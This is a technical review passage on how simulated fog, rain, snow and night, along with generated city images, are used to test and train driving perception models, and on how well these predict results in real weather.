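The rendered rain also lacks wet roads, reflections and dark clouds. To add them, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues trained CycleGAN on dry and rainy nuScenes images (*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, 2020). It learned to make a dry street look wet, but it blurred the whole image and sometimes added the reflection of a pole that wasn't there. CycleGAN also can't control the amount of rain, so they tried adding the physics-based rain streaks to its output.

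Sixty-seven people judged how realistic the rain looked, and their answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Real photos scored 0.77, CycleGAN images 0.68, physical rain 0.44 and the combination of CycleGAN and physical rain 0.52. How realistic an image looks to people is a poor guide to how much it affects a model. The CycleGAN images reduced a detector's performance about as much as physical rain at 100 millimetres per hour, but they barely affected a network that estimates distances. For that network, the combination produced errors 80 to 100% larger than physical rain alone.

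### Simulating the whole street

In a full simulation, the street, the traffic and the weather are all artificial. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used the driving simulator CARLA to create *SHIFT*, a dataset of 4,850 sequences with 2.5 million labelled frames from eight virtual locations. They could set the time of day, clouds, rain, fog and the number of vehicles and pedestrians separately. In 600 sequences, the conditions change gradually, for example from day to night, which lets researchers test models that adapt while driving.

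The models in this table trained on clear daytime scenes from SHIFT. Segmentation scores are mIoU and detection scores are mAP:

| Task | Clear day | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 83.6 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| 2D detection | 46.9 | 41.1 | 21.0 | 41.3 | 37.3 | 15.4 |

The detection and segmentation models both do worst at night, but fog and rain affect them differently. In relative terms, fog lowers the detection score by 55% and rain by 12%, while fog lowers the segmentation score by 25% and rain by 35%. How the two tasks are scored could explain part of this difference. Fog mainly hides distant objects, which count as much as near ones in the detection score but cover few of the pixels used to score segmentation.

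The ranking of rain and fog also depends on how strong Sun and colleagues made each one. No amount of fog naturally corresponds to a given amount of rain, so different strengths could reverse the ranking.

The models scored on SHIFT were trained and tested in the same simulated world, so the scores in the table don't measure any drop in performance from moving to real roads.

### Corrupting lidar scans as well

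Similar tests exist for 3D perception. RoboBEV corrupts the camera images in nuScenes, Robo3D corrupts lidar scans, and nuScenes-C corrupts both. They also cover faults that tests on single photos can't, such as a failed camera or missing lidar beams.

To test a detector that combines sensors, the simulated weather has to be consistent across all of them. Real fog degrades lidar even more than it degrades cameras. If a test adds fog only to the images, the lidar data is unaffected, and a detector that uses both will seem far safer in fog than it is.

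### What simulated weather can and can't test

Researchers still simulate weather because they can choose its severity. *CD-Buffer* (Song, Kim and Hwang, 2026) uses Foggy Cityscapes, and KITTI with fog and rain added by Halder's method, to test detectors that adapt while in use. It finds that adding small correction modules to a network works better in moderate fog, while switching off the most disturbed features works better in severe fog. Finding this with real data would have required recordings of comparable streets in several densities of fog.

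A simulation can reveal only the problems caused by effects its designers included. Tremblay and colleagues looked at the real rain images in nuScenes and saw dark skies and blurred drops on the lens, but no falling rain. Physical rain rendering adds visible streaks and leaves the lens clean, so a detector could cope well with the streaks and still miss a pedestrian behind a drop.

The generic snow corruption has a similar problem, because it adds flakes but leaves the grass green and the edge of the road visible. Tests on real snow in ACDC showed how badly networks trained on Cityscapes do on snow-covered terrain, but a test with added flakes wouldn't have.

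Darkening a daytime photo doesn't add night-time effects such as headlights, glare and their reflections on wet asphalt, because adding them requires information about where the lamps are and which surfaces they light. A full simulator has this information, but the result depends on how well it models lamps and materials.

Adding fog or rain to a photo doesn't change the traffic in it. In real rain, people may carry umbrellas, cyclists may stay at home and drivers may leave larger gaps. Keeping the traffic fixed is the right choice for measuring how fog or rain affects an image, but it leaves out some of what a detector has to handle on a wet evening. SHIFT can vary the number of cars and pedestrians, but someone has to decide how many there should be in the rain.

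## Whether simulated weather predicts results in real weather

A developer might use simulated weather to choose between models, to forecast how much accuracy a model will lose in real fog or snow, or to train a model for such conditions. Simulated weather that works for one of these purposes may not work for the others. If every model loses 10 points of accuracy in simulated fog and 30 in real fog, the simulation ranks the models correctly but underestimates the loss by 20 points.

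### Ranking segmentation models

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the same segmentation models on simulated and real weather. They list 26 combinations of segmentation method and image network, all trained on Cityscapes, from UNet (2015) to SegFormer, Mask2Former and InternImage. Each model labelled the real images in ACDC and the Cityscapes validation images with each of the 15 Common Corruptions applied at severity 3.

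The measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a model's mIoU on the simulated images, y is its mIoU on the real ones, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. The correlation r is 1 if the points (x, y) lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

| Simulated | Real | r | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
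| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The ranges in the last column come from a standard formula that treats the 26 models as independent. But six are different sizes of SegFormer and five are different sizes of InternImage, so the true uncertainty is larger. The results for fog and brightness are compatible with no relation.

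A model's score on its worst corruption correlates slightly better with its ACDC score than its mean score across corruptions does. Two other accuracy measures gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.86, so the result doesn't depend on using mIoU.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, and even that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images". They also write that the corruptions are not reliable for every type of weather, which fits their numbers much better.

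#### Better models score higher on everything

A good model tends to score higher than a bad one on any street image, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests have no weather effects in common. Suppose the score on clear images has a correlation of 0.85 with both the simulated mean and the ACDC score. If the two tests shared nothing else, their correlation would still be 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which is close to the measured 0.759. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well the clear score alone predicts the ACDC score, which would be the obvious comparison.

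Some evidence suggests that simulation adds information. SegFormer and HRNet score about the same on Cityscapes but 24 points apart on ACDC, so testing on clear images wouldn't have revealed the difference. Testing on artificially corrupted images might have, since transformers like SegFormer generally lose less accuracy on them than convolutional networks like HRNet.

But this raises another problem. Of the 26 models, 12 are older convolutional networks and 14 are newer designs. A large difference between the two groups can produce a high correlation even if the simulation can't rank the models within either group, as in this invented example:

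| Model | Simulated weather | Real weather |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 50 | 32 |
| Older model B | 54 | 28 |
| Newer model A | 66 | 58 |
| Newer model B | 70 | 54 |

The correlation between results in simulated and real weather is 0.92, but in both groups the model that does best in simulation is not the best in real weather. A developer in 2026 is more likely to choose between two recent networks than between a recent one and UNet. Correlations within each group would show whether the simulation helps with that choice.

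#### What the individual corruptions measure

The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so its weak correlation with night is expected and does not show how well simulated darkness predicts results at night. None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain either, so the study tests rankings in real rain only as part of the ACDC total.

Snow has the highest correlation, even though the simulated flakes never settle on the ground. This may be because the snow corruption is a good general stress test. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, which repeats the comparison, reports a strong correlation between simulated snow and the score on ACDC as a whole, although three quarters of ACDC's images come from other conditions. Simulated frost also predicts results in real fog better than simulated fog does. How well a corruption separates robust models from fragile ones may matter more than whether its name matches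 the real weather.

The simulated fog has the same strength at every distance, which is one possible reason for its weak result. It may also be too mild at severity 3. If it barely affects the models, their scores mostly reflect how well they do on clear images. Agnihotri and colleagues tested only one severity and mention this as a limitation.

ACDC also differs from Cityscapes in its streets and camera, and the simulated images don't reproduce either difference. These differences could lower the correlation, because some models may perform badly with the new camera but well in fog. They could also raise it if the corruptions measure sensitivity to any change in the image. A cleaner test would add simulated fog to ACDC's labelled clear images and compare the scores with those on the real fog images from the same roads.

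### Object detectors have no matching test

The evidence from ACDC covers only segmentation. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also has results for object detectors, but all their bad conditions are simulated.

Detectors' scores on clear and corrupted photos are strongly correlated, which supports the concern about general quality, at least for detection. The ranking of segmentation models on clear images carries over well from Cityscapes to ADE20K, a dataset of more general photos, but their ranking on their worst corruption carries over only weakly. Since that ranking changes with the photos to which the corruption is added, it may not hold on a different road in real fog.

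The detectors were also tested on a second set of simulations, 3D Common Corruptions, which use the distance to each part of the scene. Average scores on the two sets correlate strongly, so the benchmark paper recommends comparing detectors on the 2D set, which needs less computing time. This may be sensible, but agreement between two simulations doesn't show that either predicts results in real weather.

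The same results show that a correlation reveals little about how well detectors perform. Scores on most corruptions are reasonable, but the detectors fail almost completely on a few of the 3D ones, including fog. Different simulations would therefore lead to very different conclusions about whether a detector is usable in fog, even if they ranked the detectors alike.

### The size of the loss

To check a forecast, researchers need scores from one model in clear, simulated and real weather. Agnihotri and colleagues have such scores for segmentation, but show them only as points in plots. Song and colleagues give exact numbers for Faster R-CNN. They trained it on Cityscapes and tested it without adaptation on Foggy Cityscapes and ACDC. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is above 0.5:

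| Test images | mAP | Change from clear |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 24.8 | |
| Simulated fog, visibility 300 m | 18.4 | −26% |
| Simulated fog, visibility 150 m | 11.9 | −52% |
| ACDC fog | 16.5 | −33% |
| ACDC snow | 11.0 | −55% |
| ACDC rain | 7.8 | −68% |
| ACDC night | 4.8 | −80% |

The loss in real fog lies between the two simulated losses. By interpolation, simulated fog with a visibility of about 230 metres would lower the score by the same amount. This match isn't a successful forecast, because a simulation with adjustable density can match almost any loss once the loss is known. Predicting the loss would require measuring the visibility on the real road first and then simulating fog of the same density. The ACDC paper gives no visibility in metres.

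Two tests with simulated fog gave similar results. The Faster R-CNN that Michaelis and colleagues tested lost 31% at 300 metres and 49% at 150 metres, close to the 26% and 52% here, although it was a much better detector. The effect of simulated fog on this type of detector therefore seems fairly stable.

The loss in real fog varies more. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear BDD100K images lost at most 3% on ACDC's fog images, compared with 33% here. The two studies scored different classes and used different detectors, but the training data probably matters too. A detector trained on BDD100K's more varied roads may be less affected by the change of place and camera. If so, much of the 33% loss comes from that change rather than from fog, and the match with the simulation is partly a coincidence.

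For rain, the closest comparison is between two versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained on KITTI and the other on Cityscapes. The KITTI version's score fell by 19% in simulated rain of 75 millimetres per hour, 24% at 100 and 45% at 200. The Cityscapes version's score fell by 68% in ACDC's real rain, which can't have stayed near 200 millimetres per hour for long. The larger loss in real rain could come from effects that the simulation leaves out, such as drops on the windshield, or from the change of camera and streets, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

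Song and colleagues didn't simulate snow or night, so there is no comparable prediction for this detector's losses of 55% and 80% in those conditions.

### Ranking methods that adapt while driving

Simulated weather could still help researchers choose between ways of repairing a model. Song and colleagues tested five methods of test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting to unlabelled images as they arrive. BufferTTA adds small correction modules to the network, and PruningTTA switches off the features that the new conditions disturb most. ActMAD adjusts the whole network so that its features have the same average and spread as during training. WHW adds modules that adjust the features of the whole image and of individual objects.

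CD-Buffer, the method that Song and colleagues propose, combines corrections with switching off. It treats each channel, which is one type of feature that the network calculates across the image, separately:

1. Before use, it stores the average and spread of each channel on the clear training images.
2. For each batch of 16 new images, it calculates how far each channel is from its stored average. This distance is D.
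3. It gives each channel a mask score s and penalises high scores where D is large. The 5% of channels with the lowest scores in the network are switched off.
4. Small modules add corrections to the features, with the strongest corrections where channels are off or close to it.
5. It adjusts the modules, the mask scores and part of the original network to reduce the loss below.

loss = Σ (|μ − μ₀| + |σ − σ₀|) + 0.05 × average of D × |s|

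In the first part, μ and σ are the average and spread of the features on the new images, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the stored values. The sum is over the network's layers. The loss doesn't depend on whether the boxes are right, so the method relies on the assumption that more familiar features lead to better detections.

These are the mAP scores, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Simulated fog, KITTI, 50 m | Simulated fog, KITTI, 375 m | Simulated fog, Cityscapes, 150 m | Real fog | Real snow | Real night |
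|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.27 | 69.57 | 11.87 | 16.50 | 11.04 | 4.83 |
| BufferTTA | 23.21 | 73.70 | 14.67 | 24.16 | 17.18 | 6.98 |
| PruningTTA | 33.97 | 70.60 | 17.39 | 19.76 | 14.93 | 6.39 |
| ActMAD | 39.65 | 65.55 | 16.53 | 18.39 | 10.56 | 5.56 |
| WHW | 34.38 | 72.73 | 14.72 | 23.41 | 16.99 | 6.73 |
| CD-Buffer | 44.80 | 74.97 | 18.39 | 24.45 | 15.41 | 8.92 |

CD-Buffer comes first in real fog and in all three simulated columns, so a researcher looking only for the best method would have chosen correctly. The order of the other four is much less stable. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

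ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The five methods' ranks in simulated Cityscapes fog at 150 metres differ from their ranks in real fog by 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 places. BufferTTA changes the most, from last in the simulated fog to second in the real fog. The squared differences add up to 18, so Spearman's rank correlation ρ is 1 − (6 × 18)/(5 × 24), or 0.1.

By contrast, thin simulated fog on KITTI, with 375 metres of visibility, gives exactly the same order as real fog, while at 50 metres ρ is again 0.1. Simulated fog can therefore give the correct ranking of these methods at one density and an almost random one at another. A researcher wouldn't know which density to use without first testing on real images.

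Simulated and real weather can rank adaptation methods differently even when they reduce a detector's performance by similar amounts. The unadapted detector loses 52% in simulated Cityscapes fog at 150 metres and 55% in real snow. Yet PruningTTA scores 2.7 points higher than BufferTTA in the simulated fog and more than 2 points lower in real snow. In the simulated tests, switching features off works better than adding corrections in severe conditions, but this doesn't hold in real snow or at night.

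The five methods rank in the same order in real fog as in real night, although the two conditions look very different. Two random orderings of five methods would match only once in 120 times. Perhaps the order depends on something that all of ACDC's images share, such as the camera and the Swiss roads. CD-Buffer's results fit this idea, since it recovers 96% of the original loss in real fog but only about half in simulated Cityscapes fog. A new camera's colours and contrast may be easier to correct for than fog that nearly hides objects. Simpler traffic in the fog images could also explain the high score.

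Researchers still test new adaptation methods on simulated corruptions. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested models that plan a car's path from sensor data. They added fog, snow, brightness changes and random noise to nuScenes images at the highest severity. For UniAD, one of the models, the average distance between the planned and the driven path rose from 0.94 to 1.03 metres in fog and to 1.38 metres with random noise, which doesn't correspond to any weather.

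Fang and colleagues' adaptation method removed an average of 58% of the path error that simulated fog added across six models. For UniAD, it removed a third, or 3 centimetres. A high percentage can therefore be a very small improvement if the fog added little error to begin with. nuScenes also contains real rain and night scenes, which would be a useful check on the result, although most available models have trained on such scenes.

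### Training on simulated fog

In the ACDC paper, Sakaridis and colleagues scored several older segmentation models that had trained for fog or darkness. SFSU trained on Foggy Cityscapes. CMAda trained on another version of that simulated fog and also on Foggy Zurich, a set of real fog images that it used without labels. The scores are mIoU on ACDC:

| Model | Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
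|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| SFSU | Simulated fog | 45.6 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 41.4 |
| CMAda | Simulated and real fog | 51.2 | 32.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| DMAda | Real twilight and night images | 50.7 | 32.7 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| GCMA | Cityscapes and Dark Zurich | 52.4 | 42.9 | 58.0 | 53.8 |

Training on simulated fog alone didn't improve results in real fog. SFSU scores 0.8 points lower than RefineNet, but that difference is too small to show that the simulated fog did harm. CMAda scores 4.8 points higher than RefineNet, most likely because of the real images, though the change in the simulated fog may have contributed. The comparison also assumes that the models use the same network.

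CMAda improves almost as much in snow as in fog, so its gain isn't specific to fog. DMAda, which never trained on fog, scores within half a point of it on the fog images, and GCMA scores higher than CMAda there. Foggy Zurich and Dark Zurich show Swiss streets, which may explain part of these gains, but MGCDA, which also used Dark Zurich, scores only 45.9 in fog.

Crude simulations can sometimes improve results in real weather. Li and colleagues randomly deleted and shifted lidar points without following the physics of any particular weather, and this raised scores on real bad-weather scans. It may have worked because it trained the network to handle missing and displaced points in general, including those caused by a different mounting or road.

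### Training on realistic rain

More realistic simulated rain might help, even though simple simulated fog did not. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from the company neurocat that uses the distance and class of each pixel, so it can add reflections of objects to a wet street. The physics-based rain streaks of Halder and colleagues don't include these reflections.

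They also suggest choosing the strength of the effects with a classifier trained to distinguish clear images from real bad-weather images by the features inside the perception model. The developer picks the settings that produce images the classifier labels as real bad weather. This measures the effect on the model directly, rather than how realistic the images look to people, but it requires some real images of that weather.

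Their detection experiment used the Zenseact Open Dataset (ZOD), which has 100,000 road images in various weather. Faster R-CNN trained on 2,000 clear images, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 clear and 1,000 real rain images. The scores are mAP:

| Training images | Clear | Real rain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24.5 | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| Clear, randomly mirrored | 25.7 | 23.3 | 2.4 |
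| Same, with simulated rain | 25.9 | 23.7 | 2.2 |
| Clear, each grouped with three rainy versions | 26.3 | 23.9 | 2.4 |

Training with the best version of the simulated rain improves the score by 1.8 points in both real rain and clear weather, so the gap between them doesn't shrink. Mirroring images, which has nothing to do with rain, gives a gain two thirds as large. The simulated rain seems to have worked as another way of adding variety to a small training set.

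The small initial loss also limits what the test can show. ZOD's rain label covers both downpours and roads still wet after rain. Hammam and colleagues noticed this and began to label the images by visible drops, cloud colour and road wetness, but the table covers all kinds of rain images.

In a second experiment, the researchers used DeepLabV3+ for segmentation. Its mIoU rose from 37.4 to 53.6 on ACDC rain images, a relative gain of 43%, but fell from 72.8 to 64.8 on clear Cityscapes images. The gain is hard to attribute to simulated rain because the training set also included 300 real ACDC images. For comparison, labels for only 100 ACDC images raised DeepLabv2's score by 9 points. The test set was also small, with only 100 images for each condition. To isolate the effect of the simulation, the researchers would have to compare a model trained with the 300 real images alone to one trained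 with the same images plus simulated rain.

### Generated images of another city

Image corruptions cannot simulate a new city. A corruption turns an image x with labels y into an altered image f(x) and leaves y unchanged, so the road still bends in the same place and the same cars are on it. In a new city, junctions have different shapes, there may be more motorcycles or autorickshaws, and traffic may keep to the other side. Adding these differences to an existing photo would make its original labels wrong.

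Researchers can imitate single parts of a change of city, for example by mirroring images to swap the side of traffic or by resizing the cars in lidar scans. Generative models can change much more of a scene's appearance at once. CityGen, by Qian and colleagues, makes Boston-style images of Singapore scenes with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At every step, the model uses outlines of the Singapore scene's lanes and bounding boxes to position things, and a description of Boston, written by a model that processes both images and text, to set their appearance.

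To learn this, the diffusion model receives real images with added noise ε and has to predict the noise:

loss = |ε − predicted noise|²

On CityTransfer, Qian and colleagues also compared CityGen with other sources of extra training images. All the models in this table then trained on real Singapore images, and the test images are real photos of Boston:

| Extra training images | Detection mAP | Map IoU | Path error |
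|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.05 m |
| Image-based augmentation | 11.4 | 45.6 | 1.03 m |
| MagicDriveV2 | 10.1 | 38.3 | 1.07 m |
| Panacea | 10.8 | 39.8 | 0.98 m |
| Epona | 12.3 | 46.9 | 1.00 m |
| CityGen, no descriptions | 10.3 | 45.3 | 1.13 m |
| CityGen, Singapore descriptions | 11.2 | 46.1 | 1.17 m |
| CityGen, Boston descriptions | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.98 m |

Generated images don't always help. Images from MagicDriveV2 and Panacea, two other generative models, lower the map score by 5.2 and 3.7 points. Changing existing images instead of generating new ones gives about 40% of CityGen's gain in detection. Much of what looks like adaptation to a city may therefore come from added variety, as with the simulated rain on ZOD.

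The Boston descriptions seem to matter. Replacing them with Singapore descriptions, with the same generator and scene layouts, removes almost two thirds of the gain on both maps and detection. This is better evidence than the comparison with other generators, which may differ from CityGen in many ways. As in the fog results, real unlabelled images from the target, here in the form of descriptions, helped more than altered source images alone.

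The effect on planning is less clear. CityGen lowers the average collision rate from 0.442% to 0.350%, below the 0.373% of the reference model trained on all of nuScenes. Artificial Boston images are unlikely to be better for safety than real ones, so differences of this size are probably noise.

CityGen keeps Singapore's road layout, so cars in its version of Boston still drive on the left. Its images can therefore prepare a model for brick buildings and different trees, but not for unfamiliar junctions.

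Qian and colleagues used the generated images for training. To find out whether such images can replace a test in the real city, they would have to score models on both generated Boston scenes and the real Boston photos, then compare the results. Unless the generator also produced Boston's road layouts, the generated scenes would leave out the difference between cities that probably matters most for drawing maps.
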